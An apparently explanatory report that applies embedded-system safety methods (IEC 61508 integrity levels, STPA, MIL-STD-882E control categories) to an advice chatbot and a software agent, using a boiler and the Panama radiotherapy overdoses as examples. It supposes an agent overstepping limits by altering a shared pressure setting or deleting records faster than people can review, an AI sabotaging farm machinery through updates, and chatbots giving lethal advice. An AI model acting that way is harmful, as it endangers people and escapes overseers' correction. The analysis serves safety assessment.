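# Can the safety of AI systems without actuators be assessed like that of embedded systems?

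## How the safety of an embedded system is assessed

An embedded system is a computer built into a machine or plant that it monitors or controls, such as the unit that works a car's anti-lock brakes or the dose control of a radiotherapy machine. Because such a computer moves physical things, a design mistake can injure people, so engineers have an established way of assessing this danger before the machine goes into use. They ask what harm the machine could do, how severe and how likely that harm would be, what could cause it, and whether the risk left after precautions is acceptable.

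Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems are not embedded in this sense. They produce text or run commands on other computers. They have no actuator, the part, such as a valve, motor or brake, that turns a control signal into a physical effect. Some engineers therefore treat them as low-risk, while others answer that a system can do serious harm through the people who follow its advice or the software it operates. Judging between these views requires knowing what the established assessment consists of, which the example of a steam boiler is enough to show.

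### The control loop

The boiler is a closed vessel in which a burner turns water into steam. A sensor measures the pressure. A controller, here a small computer, compares the reading with the target pressure and sends signals to two actuators: a fuel valve that turns the burner up or down, and a relief valve that lets steam out. The controlled process is what happens to the water and steam in the vessel. The sensor then measures the resulting pressure, and the loop repeats.

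Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, describes this loop in a column in Communications of the ACM. She adds that a human can fill any role in it. An attendant who reads a gauge and turns a wheel closes the same loop as the computer.

A controller acts on its model of the process, which can be wrong. If scale blocks the pipe to a boiler's pressure sensor, the reading may stay at 1.8 bar while the real pressure climbs past 2.6 bar. The controller then keeps the relief valve shut, which would be correct at 1.8 bar. Leveson considers this kind of mismatch the most common cause of accidents that stem from unsafe controller action. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Unfolding the spacecraft's legs produced false signals in the touchdown sensors, and the software shut down the descent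 engines 40 metres above the surface. No part of the spacecraft had broken. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements.

### The system, its losses and its hazards

An assessment starts by defining the system and its use. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for this field. In its basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) insists that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. For the boiler, these are the vessel, burner, sensor, controller, valves and the attendant's instructions. Suppose the boiler heats a school from the basement and runs unattended at night. The pupils and the building lie outside the boundary, but the harm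 an explosion could do depends on them, so the same boiler would be far less dangerous in a shed in a field, even though it would be just as reliable.

Engineers next list the losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected regard as unacceptable. For the boiler, these are death and injury first, then damage to the building. Sources disagree somewhat about what else to include. IEC defines safety in terms of physical injury and damage to people's health, including harm that arises indirectly through damage to property or the environment, although it allows engineers to use the standard for systems whose failure would mainly cost money. Leveson and Thomas include the loss of anything that stakeholders value, such as reputation or sensitive information. A wiped database is therefore an ordinary loss under their definition, but IEC's standard covers it only if engineers extend the standard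 beyond physical harm.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. In a boiler, pressure above what the vessel can withstand is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends on who is in the basement at the time, which the boiler's designers cannot control. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, uses a broader international definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which would cover hot steam itself. Leveson and Thomas exclude any state that the system needs to do its job. Under their definition, flight is not a hazard even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because an aircraft has to fly. Similarly, a boiler full of steam is not a hazard, but excess pressure is, and so is steam escaping where people stand.

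A jammed relief valve does not belong on the list of hazards either, since it is a possible cause of excess pressure. The distinction matters because an analyst who begins with broken parts tends to overlook accidents in which no part breaks. After listing the hazards, the analyst restates each one as a constraint. For excess pressure, the constraint is that the pressure must stay below the vessel's limit, and if it ever exceeds the limit, something must detect this and bring it down.

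### Grading the risk and tracing the causes

Risk is the severity of a possible harm combined with its probability. According to the textbook chapter *Safety*, which covers products that contain machine learning, rough classes such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough to show which hazards need attention first, so exact figures are rarely necessary at this stage. IEC illustrates the grading with a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. If the mechanism that stops the blade fails, the blade might bruise the operator's hand or sever it. The operator might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The worse the possible injury or the more often the operator lifts the cover, the more dependable the mechanism has to be. In the school's boiler, a rupture is improbable but could kill several people, while a scald from a leaking joint is more likely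 but less severe.

Engineers then look for the possible causes of each hazard. Four techniques are the most common in the literature. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a table to list how each component can fail and the effects of each failure. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes joined by AND and OR. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks what would happen if there were too much or too little of each intended function, or if it came too late. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe control actions and interactions, including those that occur when nothing has failed.

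Leveson and Thomas give a chain of events for a pressurised tank that also applies to the boiler. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened wall gives way at some operating pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. A barrier, such as a coating, an inspection or a screen, could interrupt the chain at each step.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international vocabulary in defining a failure as the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform it within specified limits. Corrosion and a bad specification cause different kinds of failure. Corrosion causes random failures, which come from wear or chance, and engineers can measure their rate on many identical parts. If a manufacturer tests a thousand relief valves of one type every year and finds three that stick, it has a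 usable estimate of how likely the next valve is to stick.

A systematic failure is built in by design, specification or training, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. Suppose someone types 6.2 bar into the specification instead of 2.6. Every boiler in the series will then hold its relief valve shut at 3 bar, and a second identical controller would make the same error. Counting past failures is of little use in assessing such an error, because the outcome depends on whether the triggering condition arises, not on the age of the part. Software does not wear out, so Khlaaf treats all software failures as systematic.

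Much of the danger appears to be systematic. IEC (2022) cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that sorted 34 incidents involving control systems by the phase in which the main cause arose. Specification accounted for 44 per cent, design and implementation for 15, installation and commissioning for 6, changes after commissioning for 20, and operation and maintenance for 15. In nearly two thirds of the incidents, therefore, the main cause was present before the system entered service. Thirty-four incidents from chemical plants and machinery are a small sample for estimating percentages, but the large share attributed to specification is consistent with Leveson's experience. Among the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined, she found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

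### Safety functions and integrity levels

After engineers find the hazards and their causes, they set requirements. Many of these fall under functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a relief valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler rises provides functional safety. A thicker boiler wall also improves safety, but not functional safety, because it doesn't respond to any input.

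Under IEC 61508, the hazard analysis determines what each such safety function must do, and the risk assessment determines how dependably it must do it, which the standard calls safety integrity. In an IEC example that closely matches the boiler, the relief valve must open within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar, and the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

The factor comes from a comparison. Suppose that without the relief function the boiler would kill one person about every 10 years, and that the school and its regulator will tolerate one such death in 1,500 years. The function must then make the event 150 times rarer. If it is the only protection, it may fail on at most one demand in 150, a demand being an occasion on which the pressure reaches the limit:

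(1/1,500) ÷ (1/10) = 1/150 ≈ 0.0067

The severity stays as it was, because a rupture that does occur will be no gentler.

The standard sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only on occasional demand, the bands are these:

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
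| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The boiler's relief function needs SIL 2 because its allowed probability of failure on demand is 0.0067. For functions that work constantly or very often, such as holding the pressure steady, the standard sets limits on dangerous failures per hour instead.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, not to a single component, so the term "SIL 2 software" is imprecise. The level covers everything the function needs, from the sensor through the controller to the valve, including any critical action by a human operator. If one system carries out several functions that are not sufficiently independent of one another, the strictest level among them applies to the whole system.

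The bands also make failure probabilities look more measurable than they are. A draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a manufacturer claim the target figure for a function if the manufacturer has met all the standard's requirements, including prescribed methods of specification, design and testing. Test records can support the figure of 0.0067 for the valve's spring, but for the controller's program it rests on the judgement, drawn from industrial practice, that careful methods leave few enough errors. The draft also does not allow anyone to claim, for any single system, a failure probability below 0.00001 per demand or fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

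### Safeguards, the safety case and life in service

IEC gives priority to removing a hazard through design. The school might heat its radiators with low-pressure hot water instead of steam. If it keeps the steam boiler, making it stronger does not always make it safer. *Safety* gives an example from Leveson in which a tank with thicker walls bursts less often, but at a higher pressure and more violently. A thin-walled tank with a valve that vents the gas early can be safer than the thick-walled one.

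The boiler's designers will probably add a guard, a separate and simpler mechanism that blocks or overrides unsafe outputs of the main system. One example is a spring-loaded valve that steam pressure opens without a computer, so a wrong number in the program cannot hold it shut. Another circuit might cut off the fuel and so bring the boiler to a safe state, a condition in which it can do no further harm. Boilers have a convenient safe state because they are harmless when cold, although shutting this one down leaves the school without heat.

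Safeguards multiply protection only if they fail independently. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with lithium-ion batteries whose manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke if a battery malfunctioned, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system's valves. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. The boiler's two pressure sensors would fail this way if they were on the same pipe and it became blocked.

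Somebody must then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, which the IEC defines as accepted in a given context based on society's current values. This threshold cannot be calculated. The manufacturer can argue that the boiler's risk is below it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The boiler's safety case would contain the hazard list, the reasoning behind SIL 2, the valve's test records and the software reviews, all specific to use in a school basement at a stated working pressure.

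Leveson distrusts the probabilities in such arguments. She writes that virtually every accident she has studied involved a system whose risk assessment showed that the accident could not or would not happen. Her evidence comes only from accident reports, so it doesn't show how many similar assessments proved correct. It is still a reason not to base a safety case on its probabilities when the most likely errors have been left out of the calculation.

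Assessment continues once the boiler is running. The school has the relief valve tested, records how often it opens, and compares that with the rate of once in 10 years used in the calculation. If the valve opens every month, the SIL 2 figure is based on a false assumption. After a change, the engineers return to the phase of the assessment that it affects, because changes can make a safe system unsafe. The British study traced a fifth of incidents to later modifications, and guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. IEC 61508 divides the whole process into 16 phases, the last of which is decommissioning.

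### Two systems without actuators

Everything described above is either a cause or an effect of what the boiler's valve does. The rest of this report considers the boiler alongside two AI systems that have no valve or other actuator.

The advice chatbot is a general chatbot without tools, so it cannot search the web, run code, send a message, alert a doctor or call an ambulance. People type questions about recipes, tax or a rash, and some write about being in distress. It replies in text. It cannot check whether what a person tells it is true, and it gets no information about what they did with its answer unless they write again.

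The software agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. A company has given it credentials to change the company's code, servers and databases. An employee sets a task, such as finding out why orders are getting lost. The agent then reads files, writes and runs programs, changes server settings, and alters or deletes records, choosing each command based on what the last one returned. No person approves the individual commands unless the company arranges for it. The agent does not operate valves, motors or brakes, and it can access only the systems its credentials allow.

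Both systems fit the boiler's loop only partly. Leveson holds that software "simply releases bits" and that physical harm usually requires physical energy, which the boiler has and a paragraph of text does not. But she also allows a human to serve as the actuator. *Safety* says software can cause harm either by driving a machine directly or by presenting results that people act on. IEC's guide already lists decision-support tools among the systems the standard covers, if their wrong results affect safety.

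IEC 61508's treatment of AI is still changing. The second edition, from 2010, remains in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third for early 2027. The 2025 draft sorts AI software into three technology classes. It applies to one class as it stands, to a second only with additional requirements from another document, and not to the third. It does not specify which safety integrity level a chatbot's reply to a desperate person would need, or whether such a reply is a safety function at all. This leaves open whether the absence of actuators makes the assessment unnecessary, inapplicable or different.

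## Whether software without actuators is low-risk

The view that a chatbot needs no such assessment rests on three premises. The first is that physical harm requires energy, and software outputs only bits. The second is that a person must act on the software's output before it has any effect, and can refuse to. The third is that engineers grade a system by its authority, meaning what it can cause without anyone's consent, so software with no authority needs no stringent grade. If all three hold, a company could publish the advice chatbot without listing any hazards, even though its boiler controller would need a full safety case.

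### The case for low risk

Braband and Schäbe, safety specialists at the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, make the argument most carefully in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They treat a control system as a black box. The safety integrity level (SIL) it needs depends on the consequences of its faulty behaviour, whether it contains ordinary code or a neural network. A nursing robot that carries patients would surely need a SIL, and so would a self-driving car. For assistance systems they expect "normally no SIL if a human can always override the system". For data processing, they write only that the answer depends on the results and what people do with them. They require a hazard and risk analysis in every case, even if it finds that the system needs no SIL.

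An engineer took the point about authority further in an online discussion of whether AI is a kind of software. The engineer wrote that designers of embedded control systems duplicate components because they assume any of them can fail. One electric pickup has two steering motors, two controllers, two power supplies and at least two sensors for the steering angle. The engineer expected designers to surround an AI model with ordinary software that takes control from it when the risk is high, then stops the robot or applies the brakes. They would also not let a model alter itself or receive unfiltered messages. The engineer confined these precautions to systems with actual authority, and added that "chatGPTs have no authority, vs say avionics that does". On this view, little can go wrong when a model has no authority, and conventional engineering can handle the risks when it does.

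David Manheim, whose essay had started the discussion, doubted that companies build AI systems so carefully. He also replied that the surrounding software constrains a model without controlling it. In another exchange, a commenter told Manheim that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would be "perfectly safe" on a local computer because it could only put text on the terminal. Manheim granted that such restrictions work, but only if the designers can describe in a program every output they want to rule out and their list of threats is complete. He thinks a general-purpose system cannot meet these conditions, since nobody can define in advance which outputs people will want from it. Neither side believes that text alone can operate physical equipment, but they disagree about whether the system includes anything beyond the terminal.

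In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, written for a general audience, the economics writer Noah Smith (2023) argued that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, only talk, and only when someone asks them to. They can give instructions to humans, he wrote, but not to robots. People already talk one another into destructive acts through cults, despots and social media, so he thought a society that a chatbot could talk into ruin would be unstable anyway. He also argued that organisations would hear about the first cases of bad advice and guard against more. However, Smith was asking whether chatbots could end humanity, and his essay offers little evidence that they won't cause deaths on a smaller scale.

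### Bits, energy and the whole system

Leveson agrees that software cannot catch fire or explode, and she counts the belief that software itself can be unsafe among the common misconceptions in her field. But she draws the opposite conclusion to the low-risk claim, arguing that because software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, nobody can establish that it is safe by examining it alone. Her example is a gun, which is safe to fire in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall, just as the school's boiler would be less dangerous in a field. Similarly, a chatbot's reply about how long a person can go without food is harmless to a tester but may harm a reader with an eating disorder.

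In her control loop, a human can serve as the actuator, which shows how the reply could cause harm. She objects to the usual term "cyber-physical systems" because it leaves out the people, who are almost always present, and suggests "cyber-human-physical" instead. Suppose the school replaces the wire between its boiler's controller and the relief valve with a screen that shows an attendant when to open the valve and when to keep it shut. The controller now has no actuator of its own. If it reads 1.8 bar when the real pressure is 2.6, the screen will show the instruction to keep the valve shut. If the attendant obeys, the boiler will burst, just as it would have under automatic control.

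The advice chatbot fits the same loop. A person's messages are the sensor readings it uses to estimate their condition, and its reply is the control signal. The person then carries out the reply, with energy from their own muscles, car or medicine cabinet. But a person may not follow every instruction the way a valve responds to every signal. An attendant who hears steam hissing might open the valve despite what the screen says. The loop therefore shows that software without actuators can lead to physical harm, but not how often it does. The premise about energy is true, but it supports the claim of low risk only if people refuse bad instructions often enough.

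It also covers only physical harm, while Leveson's definition of loss is broader. If the software agent wipes a company's customer records, the deletion is itself a loss, even if no physical harm follows.

A wide definition of loss also affects where the designers' responsibility ends. The engineer in the online discussion held that an AI tutor should be judged on measures such as its rate of false or inappropriate content, and that its long-term effects on the child are out of scope, just as the designers of a coal boiler don't care about the smoke after it leaves the stack. Leveson argues the opposite with a similar example, a chemical plant that produces chemicals very reliably while polluting the land around it. She calls such a plant reliable but not safe. Her position is easier to defend, because people outside a system's boundary, like the pupils above the school's boiler room, still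 suffer the losses.

### The radiotherapy accident in Panama

An accident at Panama's National Oncology Institute provides detailed evidence, from one hospital, about whether people refuse bad instructions. The institute treated cancer with a cobalt-60 unit, a machine that directs gamma rays at a tumour. Physicists entered the prescribed dose and the outlines of the blocks that would shield healthy tissue into a planning program on a separate computer, and the program calculated how long the beam should stay on. The program did not control the machine. A physicist copied the time from the printout into the patient's chart, a second physicist checked and signed the entry, and a technologist gave the treatment.

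The International Atomic Energy Agency later sent a team of doctors and physicists, who reconstructed the cause in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). The program accepted at most four shielding blocks for each direction of the beam, and one of the hospital's doctors wanted five. In August 2000 the hospital's physicists got around the limit by entering all the blocks as one, tracing a loop along the inner edges and then a second loop along the outer edges. The program gave essentially the right treatment time when they traced the loops in opposite directions, but about twice the right time when they traced both in the same direction. Nobody had written the method down, so staff traced the loops both ways.

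Twenty-eight patients received too much radiation before the physicists found the error in March 2001. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) puts the excess at between 10 and 105 per cent. The first of these patients to die had received an absorbed dose of 94 grays instead of the prescribed 40. When the IAEA team visited at the end of May 2001, eight of the 28 had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. According to Borrás, a medical physicist who took part in the investigation, 23 had died by September 2005, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation. The investigators did not attribute every death to the overdose because all the patients had cancer.

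The cobalt unit worked correctly and gave each patient the treatment time on the chart. The planning program had also passed its tests. In February 2001, while the accident was still under way, outside auditors tested it with open beams and with a single shielding block, and the doses they measured were within 2.1 per cent of those prescribed. Nobody had told them about the shortcut. Leveson warns against relying on such results, because nobody can test every input, and because a test compares software with its requirements and cannot reveal what the requirements leave out. In this case, the requirements did not include any check that the outline of a block made sense.

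At least three trained people handled each treatment time, and any of them could have refused it. The IAEA team found several reasons why nobody did:

- The second physicist's signature covered the copying from printout to chart. Staff assumed that the calculation was right, and nobody repeated it by hand or tried the new method on a tank of water standing in for a patient.
- The program gave no warning, and the diagram on the printout looked the same as it did after correct entry.
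- The technologists took no part in calculating doses. In a sample of ten other patients, most beams lasted between 0.5 and 0.8 minutes, while one overexposed patient's lasted about 1.6 minutes, but the hospital treated 70 to 80 people a day, many of them in the evening with only a technologist present.
- The staff worked at two sites, and the doctor who saw a patient during treatment was usually not the one who had prescribed it.

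The treatments continued for months despite the injuries. In November 2000 doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists went through the charts and found nothing wrong, because they still did not check the computer's calculation. Similar symptoms appeared in December. The physicists began a new search in February and found the cause in March. Organisations may therefore hear of harm long before they connect it with bad advice, which qualifies Smith's expectation that they will hear of such advice and be on their guard.

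The program's manual described it as a "decision support system" and made the user responsible for validating any result by independent means. This disclaimer assumes that a person can refuse the program's output. The IAEA team rejected the idea that the disclaimer settled the matter and concluded that planning programs are safety-related devices, for which a safety assessment is as important as it is for the cobalt unit. Both the program's users and its manufacturer faced legal consequences. Borrás reports that two of the physicists were sentenced to four years in prison and appealed, and that the US Food and Drug Administration issued an injunction to stop the manufacturer from making and distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States.

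One accident cannot show how often such accidents happen, and the comparison with a chatbot is limited because the planning program had a single purpose and its results went straight to a machine that can kill, whereas most of a chatbot's replies are about things like recipes or tax. Still, the Panama accident disproves the inference that software is low-risk if it has no actuator. It also shows that actuators are a poor guide to the number of victims. The commenter who called GPT-4 safe at a terminal also proposed tethering a surgical robot and restricting its network links, so that it could kill at most one person, the patient. The Panamanian program contributed to the overexposure of 28 people without having any actuator.

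### Access to other people's machines

In Panama, a person had to transfer every wrong number to the cobalt unit, but a network connection can remove that step. The commenter's assurance about GPT-4 excluded the case where a security flaw let the model's text run as commands on the computer. The software agent's operator deliberately lets its text run as commands, because that is how the agent does its tasks.

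Smith changed his mind on this point in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). He maintains that he was probably right about the chatbots of early 2023 but wrong about language models in general. Computer code is another language these models can learn, and developers have set them up to write and run it from start to finish. In 2023 he had written that a language model could not connect to a banking system unless people built and trained it specifically to do so. People have since built agents that routinely use other systems.

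Suppose the company that uses the software agent makes boiler controllers and updates them over the internet. While looking for an unrelated fault, the agent changes the pressure limit in a shared settings file from 2.6 bar to 6.2. The next update sends the new limit to every school that bought the controller. The agent has output only data, and each boiler supplies its own energy. The schools would never have given the agent authority over their boilers, but they gave that authority to the update service, and the agent can write to the files that the service sends out.

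The security specialist Bruce Schneier writes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he takes the risk from AI and robotics seriously because they affect the world "in a direct, physical manner" and are vulnerable to class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same type. His first reason seems to support the claim that software without actuators is low-risk, since it concerns machines that act physically. But a class break could let software elsewhere reach many of those machines.

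Smith describes larger scenarios. He notes that nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and argues that an AI that wrote this software could stop the tractors and harvesters with a malicious update, after which people would begin to starve within weeks. He considers this unlikely, mainly because several companies make competing AI systems, and farmers could use another one to repair the damage. He worries more about a terrorist who uses AI to break into automated virology laboratories. These scenarios are conjectures, and they depend on many steps that nobody has demonstrated together. The low-risk claim turns on the most ordinary of these steps, which is that software can send instructions over a network to a machine with a motor.

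The harm also depends on the equipment the software can affect. A school would survive the false pressure limit if its boiler had a spring-loaded relief valve, but might not otherwise, and the agent's designers are unlikely to know which schools have one. The engineer was right that a system's authority should determine how strictly people assess it, and the US military standard MIL-STD-882E already grades software by its control over a hazard. But authority comes from credentials and connections, which an administrator can change in an afternoon. The same language model may have no authority in the advice chatbot and a great deal in the software agent, so an assessor can't conclude from its use in a chatbot that it will have no authority elsewhere.

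### When a person in between offers protection

The important premise is now that people can refuse, and safety engineers rely on it too. Bertrand Ricque, a standards specialist at the aerospace company Safran, explained why in a message reproduced on the System Safety mailing list by Thomas (2023) in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*. Conventional safety, he wrote, depends on one of two assumptions. The first is that designers can define every system state that leads to an identified loss and keep the probability of those states tolerably low, in which case the system may act alone, as an emergency shutdown does. The second is that a human in control can arbitrate the system's decisions, which requires at least being able to perceive and interpret what is going on.

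Ricque holds that the assumption of a complete list fails for AI, because a training set is finite, the situations a system may meet are practically infinite, and a finite number divided by infinity is zero. This argument is too broad, since a well-chosen sample can represent a very large population. However, such a sample can easily miss rare and dangerous states, which are the ones the assumption is about. Nobody could list every message that a person in distress might send to the advice chatbot, or every sequence of commands open to the software agent. Anyone who calls these systems low-risk must therefore rely on the human.

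How much protection the human provides is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the advice chatbot answers a million messages from people in distress in a year, that one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, and that readers reject nine dangerous replies in ten:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 100

If 1,000 people each receive a dangerous reply and nine in ten reject it, 100 act on it. Under IEC 61508, the readers have reduced the risk by a factor of 10, the bottom of the range for SIL 1. On this view, the rule that a system needs no SIL if a human can override it transfers the safety function to the human, and assessors still have to determine how reliably the human performs it. Readers may also be least likely to reject the dangerous replies. If those replies are plausible and readers reject only one in ten, 900 people act on them.

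The simplest condition for a dependable refusal is that the person has enough time. An attendant can correct a boiler whose pressure climbs over half an hour, but not one that bursts within seconds. The software agent can issue commands faster than anyone can read them, and an employee who reviews the log in the evening can restore only what the company has backed up. The chatbot's reader usually has enough time, but may not take it if they are in acute distress.

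The person must also be competent to recognise a bad output. Panama's physicists could have calculated a treatment time by hand but failed to do so. But someone who asks the chatbot about a rash asks because they don't know what it is. Competence can also fade. Smith quotes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those given AI assistance scored 17 per cent lower than those without it on a quiz about concepts they had used a few minutes before. This was a short test of new learning and provides little evidence about experts, but developers who have not learned how code works are poorly placed to review an agent's changes to it.

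Even an expert needs information that does not come from the system under review. Ricque observes that a human supervisor can be defeated without AI, simply by replacing a car's windscreen with a video screen. The driver can still steer and brake, but can only respond to what the screen shows. The diagram on the Panamanian printout had the same effect, because it confirmed that the blocks were in the right place while the time beside it was wrong. An employee who relies on the software agent's own summary of its work is in the same position unless they can inspect the database directly.

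Finally, the person has to be willing to refuse. Heavy workloads, deadlines and a long run of correct results make refusal less likely. The software can too, if its replies influence what the reader wants, whereas a boiler cannot persuade its attendant. Phil Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the same mailing-list discussion, warned that people who have to supervise an AI under unreasonable demands can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing. He would hold the manufacturer liable whenever an AI that replaces human judgement does something that would count as negligence in a person. Smith expects economic pressure to remove people from the process wherever they slow it down.

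Plenty of software without actuators meets these conditions. A traveller who asks the chatbot for a train connection has time to check the answer against the departure board and no reason to prefer the chatbot's version. A person who writes to the same chatbot at night, alone and in despair, may have no other source to check, little capacity to judge the reply and a strong wish to believe it. Thomas proposed in the discussion that those who create risks should have to control them and provide evidence that they have done so. By that principle, a company that relies on its users to reject bad advice should have to find out whether the users in most danger do so.

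## Grading the harm and the software's degree of control

Engineers cannot examine every program as closely as a boiler's controller, so they first grade software to decide how much analysis and testing it needs. One such grade is the safety integrity level (SIL), but to assign it an assessor needs a safety function and a target failure rate. Neither the advice chatbot nor the software agent has an obvious safety function. The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) contains another method, in which assessors combine the severity of the possible harm with the degree of control the software has over it.

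This method uses the software's degree of control instead of probability because the department considers it "difficult at best" to determine how likely a single software function is to fail, and rules out using historical data to do so.

### Severity, probability and control

The assessor first places the possible harm in one of four severity categories:

| Severity | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
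|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

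The assessor then chooses one of six probability levels for the hazard as a whole. In the department's example figures, a "frequent" accident has a probability of at least 1 in 10 and an "improbable" one less than 1 in a million, with "probable", "occasional" and "remote" in between. The sixth level, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist, so training or warnings alone can never qualify a hazard for it. Severity and probability together determine the risk level. A Catastrophic accident is a High risk if it is occasional or more likely, a Serious risk if it is remote and a Medium risk if it is improbable.

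For software, the assessor replaces the probability level with one of five control categories. The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
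| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to intervene; or displays information that requires an operator to act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards in either case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
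| 5. No safety impact | Controls no hardware that matters for safety and supplies no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they may skip analysing the code, and at index 3 the design as well. At index 4 they need to do only safety-specific testing, and at index 5 none of this work. A low number means that the software needs more work, not that it is dangerous. If the developers skip the work for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as High, and a manager must decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

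The school's boiler shows that the actuator matters little in this table. An explosion could kill, so the severity is Catastrophic. The controller operates the valves, and a spring-loaded relief valve can intervene, so the software is in category 2 and has index 1. If an attendant at a screen replaces the wire to the relief valve, the software keeps the same category and index because the attendant has to act on the display immediately.

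### The advice chatbot graded for a death

If a person dies after acting on a dangerous reply from the advice chatbot, the severity is Catastrophic, but the index can be 5, 3 or 1, depending on how the assessor reads the control categories.

The most literal reading of the method puts the chatbot in category 5, but the chatbot probably fails one of that category's two conditions. The department describes its method as measuring the control that software exercises "over the hardware", and the chatbot has none, so this reading agrees with the low-risk claim that it needs no safety analysis. Category 5 also requires that the software supply no safety-significant information. It is hard to say that a reply to someone who describes the signs of a heart attack, or who writes that they no longer want to live, is not safety-significant.

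An assessor who accepts this point may move the chatbot to category 4, "influential", because people use its replies to make decisions. The index is then 3, so the developers would have to analyse the chatbot's requirements and architecture and test it in depth for safety.

The reading that gives 1 treats the chatbot as a display that calls for immediate action. This fits the message about a heart attack well, because the right response, calling an ambulance, is already known, and a chatbot that recommends rest instead fails to prevent the death. It fits less well when a person in despair writes at length over several evenings, because there may be no single predetermined action for the chatbot to display.

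The wording of category 4 is also a problem. The category covers "safety-related" information, but the department reserves that term for harm of Marginal or Negligible severity, and calls anything that could lead to Catastrophic or Critical harm "safety-critical". Under these definitions, category 4 excludes advice that could kill. Yet the matrix contains a cell for influential software and Catastrophic harm, so the standard's drafters may have used "safety-related" loosely in category 4, in its everyday sense of concerning any danger. Category 3 mentions safety-critical information, but only in systems with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. The chatbot has at most one safeguard, the reader's own judgement. Lethal advice without independent safeguards therefore fits no category well.

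It is similarly unclear whether "mishap", the department's term for an accident, covers a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot. The definition includes unintentional death, but it doesn't specify whether the intention that counts is that of the developers, who didn't intend the death, or that of the person, who may have.

Index 1 seems the most defensible choice until the developers can show independent safeguards. The first three categories differ mainly in how much stands between a software error and the accident, and for the chatbot that is very little. An appendix to the standard supports this view with example criteria that rate a defect in finished software by how many safeguards remain. If one independent interlock or human action remains to prevent a Catastrophic outcome, the risk is Serious, and if no independent interlock remains, it is High. It is doubtful that a reader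 in acute distress counts as an independent safeguard, because the chatbot's earlier replies may have influenced what the reader wants.

The department lets programmes adapt the tables with formal approval, as long as the new versions require at least as much work. A developer could therefore add a category for advice that can lead to death. The developer would also have to rethink the work the tables require. The only difference between the work for index 1 and index 2 is an analysis of the code. But a language model's behaviour depends largely on billions of numbers set in training, so reading the code that runs the model reveals little about what the chatbot will tell someone.

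### The software agent and the value of data

The software agent has plenty of control, but it is hard to decide whether the destruction it can cause counts as harm. For example, it could delete the company's customer records, which would cost $4 million to rebuild.

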